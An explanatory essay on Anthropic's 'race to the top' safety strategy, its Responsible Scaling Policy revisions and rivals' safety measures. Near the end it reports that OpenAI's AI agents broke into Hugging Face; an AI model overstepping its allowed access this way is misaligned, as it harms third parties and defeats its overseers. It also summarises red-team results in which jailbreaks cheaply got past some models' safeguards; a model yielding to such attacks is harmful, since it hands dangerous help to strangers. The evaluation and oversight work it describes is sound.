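# Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy for AI safety

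## What is the "race to the top", and how is it supposed to work?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "race to the top" for competition in which one company's responsible practices push its rivals to match them. The theory is that one careful company can make the whole industry safer this way. Amodei has warned for years that AI models like Anthropic's Claude could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. The theory is a large part of his explanation for building them despite those risks.

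Seven people left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president for research. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an early 2025 interview, he said the group had come to feel that OpenAI's leaders were not serious about building the technology in the right way. The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation. According to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, that legal form lets the board weigh a public mission against returns to investors. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees when it trained the first Claude in 2022. It is now a frontier company, meaning its models are among the most capable in existence.

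The race to the top is a claim that other companies will behave better because Anthropic exists, and it could fail even if Claude were perfectly safe. Amodei has also given reasons for building AI that don't depend on how Anthropic's rivals respond. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI would bring profound benefits if developers could contain its risks, that an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and that safety research needs powerful models because "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled". But Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, quoted the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, who thought that a developer who truly saw an existential risk in language models should stop building more advanced ones.

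### The race to the bottom

The theory starts from the worry about a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety effort to keep up with the others and all of them end up less safe than they would prefer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, worked out how this could happen in AI.

Careful development takes money and time, because a company has to test its systems, study their likely effects and sometimes delay a release. If arriving first is very valuable, the lost time matters most. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they are all building riskier systems.

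Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and they do not usually race like this. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries pay for their safety failures. They judged these forces weaker in AI, because customers and regulators both struggle to tell how safe a model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. They acknowledged that their argument requires at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and cited work arguing that late entrants often do better.

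Economists call this a collective action problem, and a little notation makes it exact. Write *a* for what a company gets when it and its rival are both careful, *b* for what it gets when it is careful alone, *c* when it is fast while the rival is careful, and *d* when both are fast. If the company puts the chance of a careful rival at *t*, then being careful is the better bet when

*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* > *tc* + (1 − *t*)*d*

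The companies have a collective action problem when this inequality fails for both of them even though both prefer *a* to *d*. The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest case because the inequality fails at every value of *t*.

Amodei thinks he has been in a prisoner's dilemma. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first Claude for more safety testing, partly because he did not want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him, "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma", meaning that he wants to change the payoffs.

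### From a good example to a "race to the top"

The idea is older than the phrase. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should set a good example and encourage others to do the same. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, added that the company published its safety research so that other organisations could use and adapt it. On 11 July 2023 Roose quoted another co-founder, Ben Mann, who hoped for "a safety race" in which each company would insist that its own model was the safest. In his Senate testimony on 25 July, Dario Amodei presented the safety measures in Claude 2 as a contribution towards a "race to the top" on safety. That seems to be the earliest dated use of the phrase by anyone at Anthropic, though an earlier one may well exist.

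By the autumn of 2023, "race to the top" was something of a company slogan. Anthropic used the phrase in September when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk. City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety* reports that the co-founder Jared Kaplan used it at a technology conference in October. A colleague who introduced *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* hoped that countries as well as companies would build on each other's ideas.

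The fullest statement came three years later, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the founders had set out to reduce the risk from AI across the whole industry, compared with a world without Anthropic. In his account, other companies could adopt the safety techniques Anthropic published. Its responsible practices would attract the best people, and rivals would feel they had to match those practices. Its detailed public analysis of the risks would improve society's oversight. He also mentioned customers and the media.

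Amodei also distinguished the strategy from a race to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Anthropic would win that race by finishing first, and its rivals' behaviour would hardly matter, whereas it succeeds in a race to the top when its rivals copy it. He compares the forces at work to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they are decentralised and mostly implicit, which he thinks leads people to underestimate them. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and offers the race to the top as a way to counteract it. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had described the same aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. Anthropic would show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

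### A two-company example

A hypothetical example shows the problem that market incentives would have to overcome. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast. Each gets 3 points if both are careful and 1 point if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Being fast is therefore better whatever the rival does, since it earns 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. So both companies go fast and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

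Now suppose a careful company with a fast rival receives a gain *g*, perhaps because it attracts recruits who want to work somewhere careful, and a fast company with a careful rival incurs a penalty *p*, perhaps because it loses those recruits or some of its customers. Against a careful rival, a company then gets 3 if it is careful and 4 − *p* if it is fast. Against a fast rival, it gets *g* if it is careful and 1 if it is fast.

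| Gain *g* | Penalty *p* | Rival is careful: payoff from careful / fast | Rival is fast: payoff from careful / fast | Where the companies settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | Both fast |
| 2 | 0 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 1 | One careful, one fast |
| 0 | 2 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | Both careful, or both fast |
| 2 | 2 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | Both careful |

If *g* = 2 and there is no penalty, the careful company does tolerably well and has no reason to go back to being fast. Its rival earns 4 by staying fast and would earn only 3 by following. The market therefore has room for one careful company, but the other has no reason to join it. The more certain the rival is that the careful company will stay careful, the more confidently it can stay fast. Askell and colleagues mention this reversal in a footnote: in an anti-coordination game, where each side does best by doing the opposite of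 the other, more trust means less reason to cooperate.

With *p* = 2 and no gain, the game becomes a stag hunt. Careful is the best reply to careful and fast is the best reply to fast, so the companies can stay careful together or fast together. With these numbers, a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If both are fast, one company can lead the other to change by becoming careful first. It gets 0 instead of 1 for a while, but if the rival believes it will stay careful, the rival does better by following (3 against 2).

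With both adjustments at 2, careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company has to trust the other. This means that the careful company must be rewarded and its rivals must also lose something by lagging. Askell and colleagues call the condition that *g* improves "low exposure" (a company loses little by being careful alone) and the one that *p* improves "low advantage" (a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival). In reality, there are more than two companies, they choose degrees of care, and outsiders often cannot tell which choice a company has made.

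### The channels of influence

Anthropic develops a safety technique, shows that it works on a competitive model and publishes it, so that rivals can use it without paying for the research. Amodei's usual examples are constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had paid for interpretability work for about four years with no commercial return, and had published all of it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company generally does not publish research that simply makes models more capable, so that its published work should advance safety more than capabilities.

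Publishing safety methods makes it less expensive for a company to be careful. In the example, that raises what a careful company earns, and if a method is useful enough to lift the 3 above 4, rivals will adopt it even if there is no penalty for refusing. Some safety techniques are this useful, because a model that follows instructions reliably is also a better product. But a technique that slows a model down or makes it turn away paying customers can be public for years without giving rivals a reason to use it.

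**Recruits.** Amodei describes this channel in most detail. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice, which he calls X, and some candidates take its job offers because of X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested in X".

This channel fits the theory best. Good researchers are scarce, so when one company hires a researcher, another loses out, and the same decision raises *g* and *p* together. But the evidence for it is thin. It is the recollection of a chief executive who has an interest in the conclusion and names neither the companies nor the practices, and a company can be interested in X without ever adopting it. The channel also works only if candidates care about X and can see it from outside, which is easier with a published policy than with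 the quality of a company's internal security. And if the people who care most about X all go to Anthropic, the other companies lose the employees who would have argued for it from within.

**Customers.** Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic sometimes holds with customers. Jack Clark, a co-founder who then ran the company's policy work, went further when he told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show in business that "a safer technology makes more money". If he is right, buyers will move towards models they can trust, and a company whose models are less trusted will lose revenue until it catches up. Even *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of the strategy, accepts a version of this, in which customers get upset when models are unreliable, companies hurry to repair them, and one company's fix puts more pressure on its competitor.

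Where customers prefer safer models, companies that lag on safety lose sales, which pushes them directly to improve. But this pressure is limited to what customers notice. A business will notice a model that misreports its own work, but it has far less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a pathogen. Askell and colleagues expected companies to underinvest in protections like these, which benefit people other than the buyer and seller. Preventing the catastrophes that most worry Anthropic mostly depends on such protections.

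**The media.** Amodei mentions the media without explaining how it would influence companies. Presumably it works through reputation: recruits, customers and politicians learn from coverage which company did what, and a company that comes out badly has a reason to improve. Mann's picture of companies arguing over whose model is safest is a contest over reputation. Press attention probably matters most because it helps the other channels work, since people can't reward a practice they have never heard of. But a company can also get coverage by issuing a press release about a safety practice, which costs much less than carrying it out.

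**Public analysis of risk.** The remaining channel is through government. Anthropic studies a danger in its own models and tells officials and the public what it found, and they can then demand safeguards from every company. Amodei's 2023 testimony is an early example. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the steps in causing biological harm that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models at the time supplied some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years. He recommended a testing and auditing regime, said that Congress could make the tests mandatory, and conceded that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially.

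This channel can reach companies that don't care about their reputation or about attracting safety-minded recruits. Unlike the other channels, a legal penalty in the example applies to a fast company whether or not its rival is careful. A fine of 2 on every fast company would make being careful the better choice for both, even without any added gain for a careful company. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that the companies' voluntary commitments could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that it was now up to governments to build regulation around them.

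A weakness of relying on Anthropic to warn about AI is that it also sells AI and chooses what to disclose. Some critics suspect that its calls for regulation are an attempt to write rules that suit large companies, which Amodei flatly denies. Its warnings matter most if making AI safe turns out to be close to impossible. Anthropic said in 2023 that its role in that case would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm".

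### Why the front of the field matters

In the November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the leading company can pull others upward with more force. He did not explain why, but the channels suggest some reasons. The leader competes for the recruits and customers that its rivals most want, so each loss hurts them. Rivals can also dismiss the careful habits of a company that is falling behind, and may even blame those habits for its position. That is harder to do when the company is beating them. The developer of the most capable model is also likely to meet new dangers first. This was part of Amodei's case to the Senate, where he said that being at the frontier let Anthropic develop safety techniques and "see ahead and warn about risks".

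Askell and colleagues give another reason, but it depends on the size of the lead. The further the leading company is ahead of its nearest rival, the less it gains by trading safety for speed, so a company with a large lead can be careful. A leader with a rival close behind is in the worst position, because close competition at the front makes the collective action problem harder to solve.

Amodei argues in a footnote that a company can start a race to the top without leading the field, contrary to what he calls a common assumption, though the effect is weaker the further behind the company is. This is more plausible for some channels of influence than for others. A small company can publish a method that everyone uses and hire people whom much larger companies wanted, and Anthropic was doing both in the summer of 2023, when it had 160 employees. A small company with a weaker product will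 find it much harder to take customers from its rivals. If the theory is right, other companies should also influence Anthropic, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they sometimes "do something great and we follow them".

Amodei's emphasis has nonetheless shifted. In the 2022 interview he wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art" and said that Anthropic should not be racing ahead. By November 2026 he was describing the advantages of leading, while admitting in the same sentence that being ahead also accelerates the field. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much more influence a company gains as it gets closer to the lead, which Amodei has not quantified.

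## What did Anthropic promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and why did it drop the promise to pause alone?

Anthropic's main tool for starting a race to the top was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Anthropic could not know then what its models would be able to do in 2026, so it made if-then commitments that required stated safeguards to be in place if a model reached a stated dangerous capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still committed the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

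The safeguards came in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and applied to more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards models at those levels would require.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would make its staff build safeguards faster, because launches would depend on them. It had also hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. It recognised from the start that it probably could not meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

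### From threshold to safeguard: biological weapons

One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model that reached it had to meet two ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard was meant to stop users from getting this help, and the security standard was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

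In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned safeguards for deployed models. It would vet any customer who needed looser controls. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, would screen requests and answers in real time, and slower systems would review conversations afterwards. Staff would quickly fix any jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

Anthropic struggled to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. The company switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

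The commitment seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to jailbreak on these topics. Many teams had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is not a neutral source, but that doubt makes his account more believable.

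Anthropic had also been loosening the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, when it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. That may be right, but the timing shows that Anthropic could change a requirement just as it was about to apply.

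### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the biological threshold above, Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as good as ASL-3, even if its rivals don't.

At the next threshold, for models that could help expert-backed teams create new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is much more demanding than its own plan. Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. This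 would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to keep out state-level thieves. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes more information, including a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

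Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and it must explain why the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, Anthropic's board must approve the report, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

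Anthropic must get an external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that outside readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. The reviewers see a nearly complete text, must have no financial interest in the company, and publish their findings. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers.

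### When Anthropic must still delay a model

An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of the promise to pause.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
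| All close competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could adopt it at no greater cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

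The table does not include a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it most worries people who fear a race to the bottom.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps these three conditions word for word. It also includes a passage, added in April, in which Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. But the meaning of "highly capable" has changed. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.4 the term applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because AI is automating the research, with further acceleration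 likely.

The doubling is a demanding test. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power normally increase effective training effort 9-fold in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, so the effort would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not count.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company can make its own models safe without making the world much safer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet and said it was preparing for it.

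Anthropic also admitted that two of its hopes had failed. Unclear test results were weak grounds for asking anyone else to act, and governments had moved slowly. The highest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had described its top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, goes further, arguing that the old promise was doing harm. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down at great cost, so its staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. He also found that impossible targets motivated people less than hard but achievable ones. He doesn't think a lone pause would work as an alarm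 while the evidence is so unclear. He expects it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, though he can imagine future circumstances where a lone pause would be right.

He also denies that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. He writes that the policy always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving a different impression.

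Earlier versions of the policy only partly support Karnofsky's account. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the exception in the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, in October 2024, broadened it to cases where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So from late 2024 Anthropic had roughly the freedom Karnofsky describes, but someone who relied on the 2023 text had good reason to expect a stronger commitment.

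### Can a conditional promise lead anyone upward?

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals lagged. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. An obvious objection is that a company cannot set an example on safety if it waits for others to act first.

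The two-company example suggests that this is too hasty. In that example, with no added gain or penalty, a rival that was sure Anthropic would stay careful did best by staying fast. But if Anthropic will copy whatever the rival does, the rival earns 3 points by being careful and 1 by being fast. A conditional promise can therefore work where an unconditional one fails, provided the rival believes it and Anthropic can see what the rival is doing.

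But the appendix is a poor version of such a promise. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment, even if the rest are careful. If every company adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and Karnofsky himself says the appendix does more to signal intentions than to solve a coordination problem.

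The value of the old promise depends on how rivals would have reacted to a pause. If they stood to lose recruits or customers by lagging on safety, they might have paused too. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the frontier would have seen the pause as an opportunity. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause.

### Transparency as the thing to copy

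Karnofsky used to expect a race to the top over the wording of companies' policies. He now hopes that companies will compete over the quality of their Risk Reports and Roadmaps. He concedes that nothing in the policy forces these documents to be good. Outsiders would have to compare them and press the companies with weaker ones to improve.

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came round to it, with reservations. They see the reporting on internal models and the concrete safety goals as gains, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and would rather it was honest about that. But the promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they don't expect admitting to unacceptable risk in a report to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies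 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They think it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that its own argument implies it should push harder for regulation.

The first serious outside reviews were published on 5 November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen private evidence and disagreed with the company in public, a kind of outside review that the old policy had never required.

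A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. If so, competition limits how open a company can be as well as how long it can pause.

Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the AI research threshold, which defines "highly capable". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on what Anthropic expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had itself crossed the threshold. The threshold developed from an earlier one, and most people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once Anthropic reached that earlier threshold.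 The definition has since changed, and the old exception might have applied. Still, Anthropic seems to have given up its promise less than a year before keeping it would have become very expensive. Karnofsky had called the change urgent partly because he thought the last chance to make it might come soon.

On 30 November, Anthropic slowed down anyway, moving the start of its next Claude model's main training run from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei said publicly that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the aim was a higher standard of safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He may extend the delay if he is disappointed with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic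 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and a six-week delay is far short of one. But the delay sets an example of restraint, which version 3.0 had made optional. It does not seem to have frightened investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Other companies could copy the delay, but they have less reason to count on Anthropic delaying again, since it chose this delay freely and can decide differently next time.

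## Have rivals raised their safety standards, and was Anthropic the cause?

Anthropic's main rivals have all adopted new safety measures since 2023, and OpenAI has followed Anthropic most closely. Anthropic's example probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because governments were asking for many of the same things and OpenAI had serious incidents of its own to respond to.

### The spread of safety frameworks

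Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Over the next 17 months, four large American rivals published policies of this kind, generally called safety frameworks.

| Company | First framework | What governments were doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | The UK had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its November summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
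| Meta | February 2025 | The Paris summit opened a week later |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The Paris summit took place that month |

Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, cites the delay as a sign that the race to the top is slow. The dates also suggest that Meta was acting on a promise to governments rather than following Anthropic. In Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and Meta published its own just before that deadline.

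OpenAI's safety policy is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, since it was published three months after the RSP and well before the Seoul summit. But OpenAI had already said in October 2023, as the UK summit approached, that it was writing such a policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea to the whole industry that autumn.

Anthropic may also have influenced its rivals through governments. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below them, which is close to Anthropic's if-then commitments. Officials can more easily ask for something that a company is already doing. Early drafts of the Seoul text, or its negotiators' recollections, could show whether the negotiators borrowed from Anthropic, from METR or from neither.

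Escape clauses also spread. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened its own exception for cases where rivals act recklessly. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If Anthropic gets credit for its rivals' frameworks, it should probably get some blame for these clauses.

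The frameworks also differed in substance. xAI's draft covered only models it had not yet begun to develop, and the company missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version by about three months.

### Do the safeguards work?

In July 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. All four developers had safety frameworks by then, so having one is weak evidence of how well a company protects its models.

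FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defences that developers already have in their products, so Google and xAI didn't need a research breakthrough to catch up. This is a problem for the part of Amodei's theory in which rivals adopt safety methods once somebody has shown they work.

FAR.AI's other tests found similar gaps. In February 2026 it reported that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme harmful views, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request without a jailbreak. In May it found that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98–100% of the time. A jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked on it unchanged. DeepSeek competes much less with Anthropic for recruits, so Anthropic's example probably puts less pressure on it.

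OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons are the most plausible case of a rival following Anthropic on substance. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, OpenAI took the same approach, classing its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activating stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published its work on classifiers that block harmful requests a few months earlier. But OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards at this level of capability, and the two companies' models were improving at a similar pace. Knowing when OpenAI began building its safeguards, and whether its engineers used Anthropic's method, would help show whether Anthropic influenced them.

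In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts grade AI companies on safety. Between the July and December 2025 editions, Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose from C to C+, and Google DeepMind rose from C− to C. Meta and xAI stayed at D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep much more powerful AI under control. The small changes in grades may reflect different questions or judges, but they are consistent with the leading companies converging while the others lag.

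### Who matched the promise of embedded evaluators?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei wanted every frontier company to do the same.

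OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and xAI's Elon Musk expressed support within hours, Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Ough was wary of such promises because OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

Anthropic started first. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team now had employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

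| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Duration | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools for six METR staff | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the project |
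| Publication | Assessors publish, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The details of METR's access come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The lengths of the OpenAI pilots come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

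OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without advance approval. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired that autumn, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

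The pilots are still worth having. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily. OpenAI is not allowed to demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Anthropic has not fully followed its own example either. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted evidence and refused to share it when the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about it. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

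### Was OpenAI responding to Anthropic?

Altman made nearly the same promise as Amodei on the same day, which is the best evidence so far that Anthropic can influence a rival. But the companies were under a lot of other pressure that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". US politicians were discussing urgent regulation. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

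That incident was a reason to use embedded evaluators regardless of what Anthropic did. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from more evaluation work, but its argument seems right.

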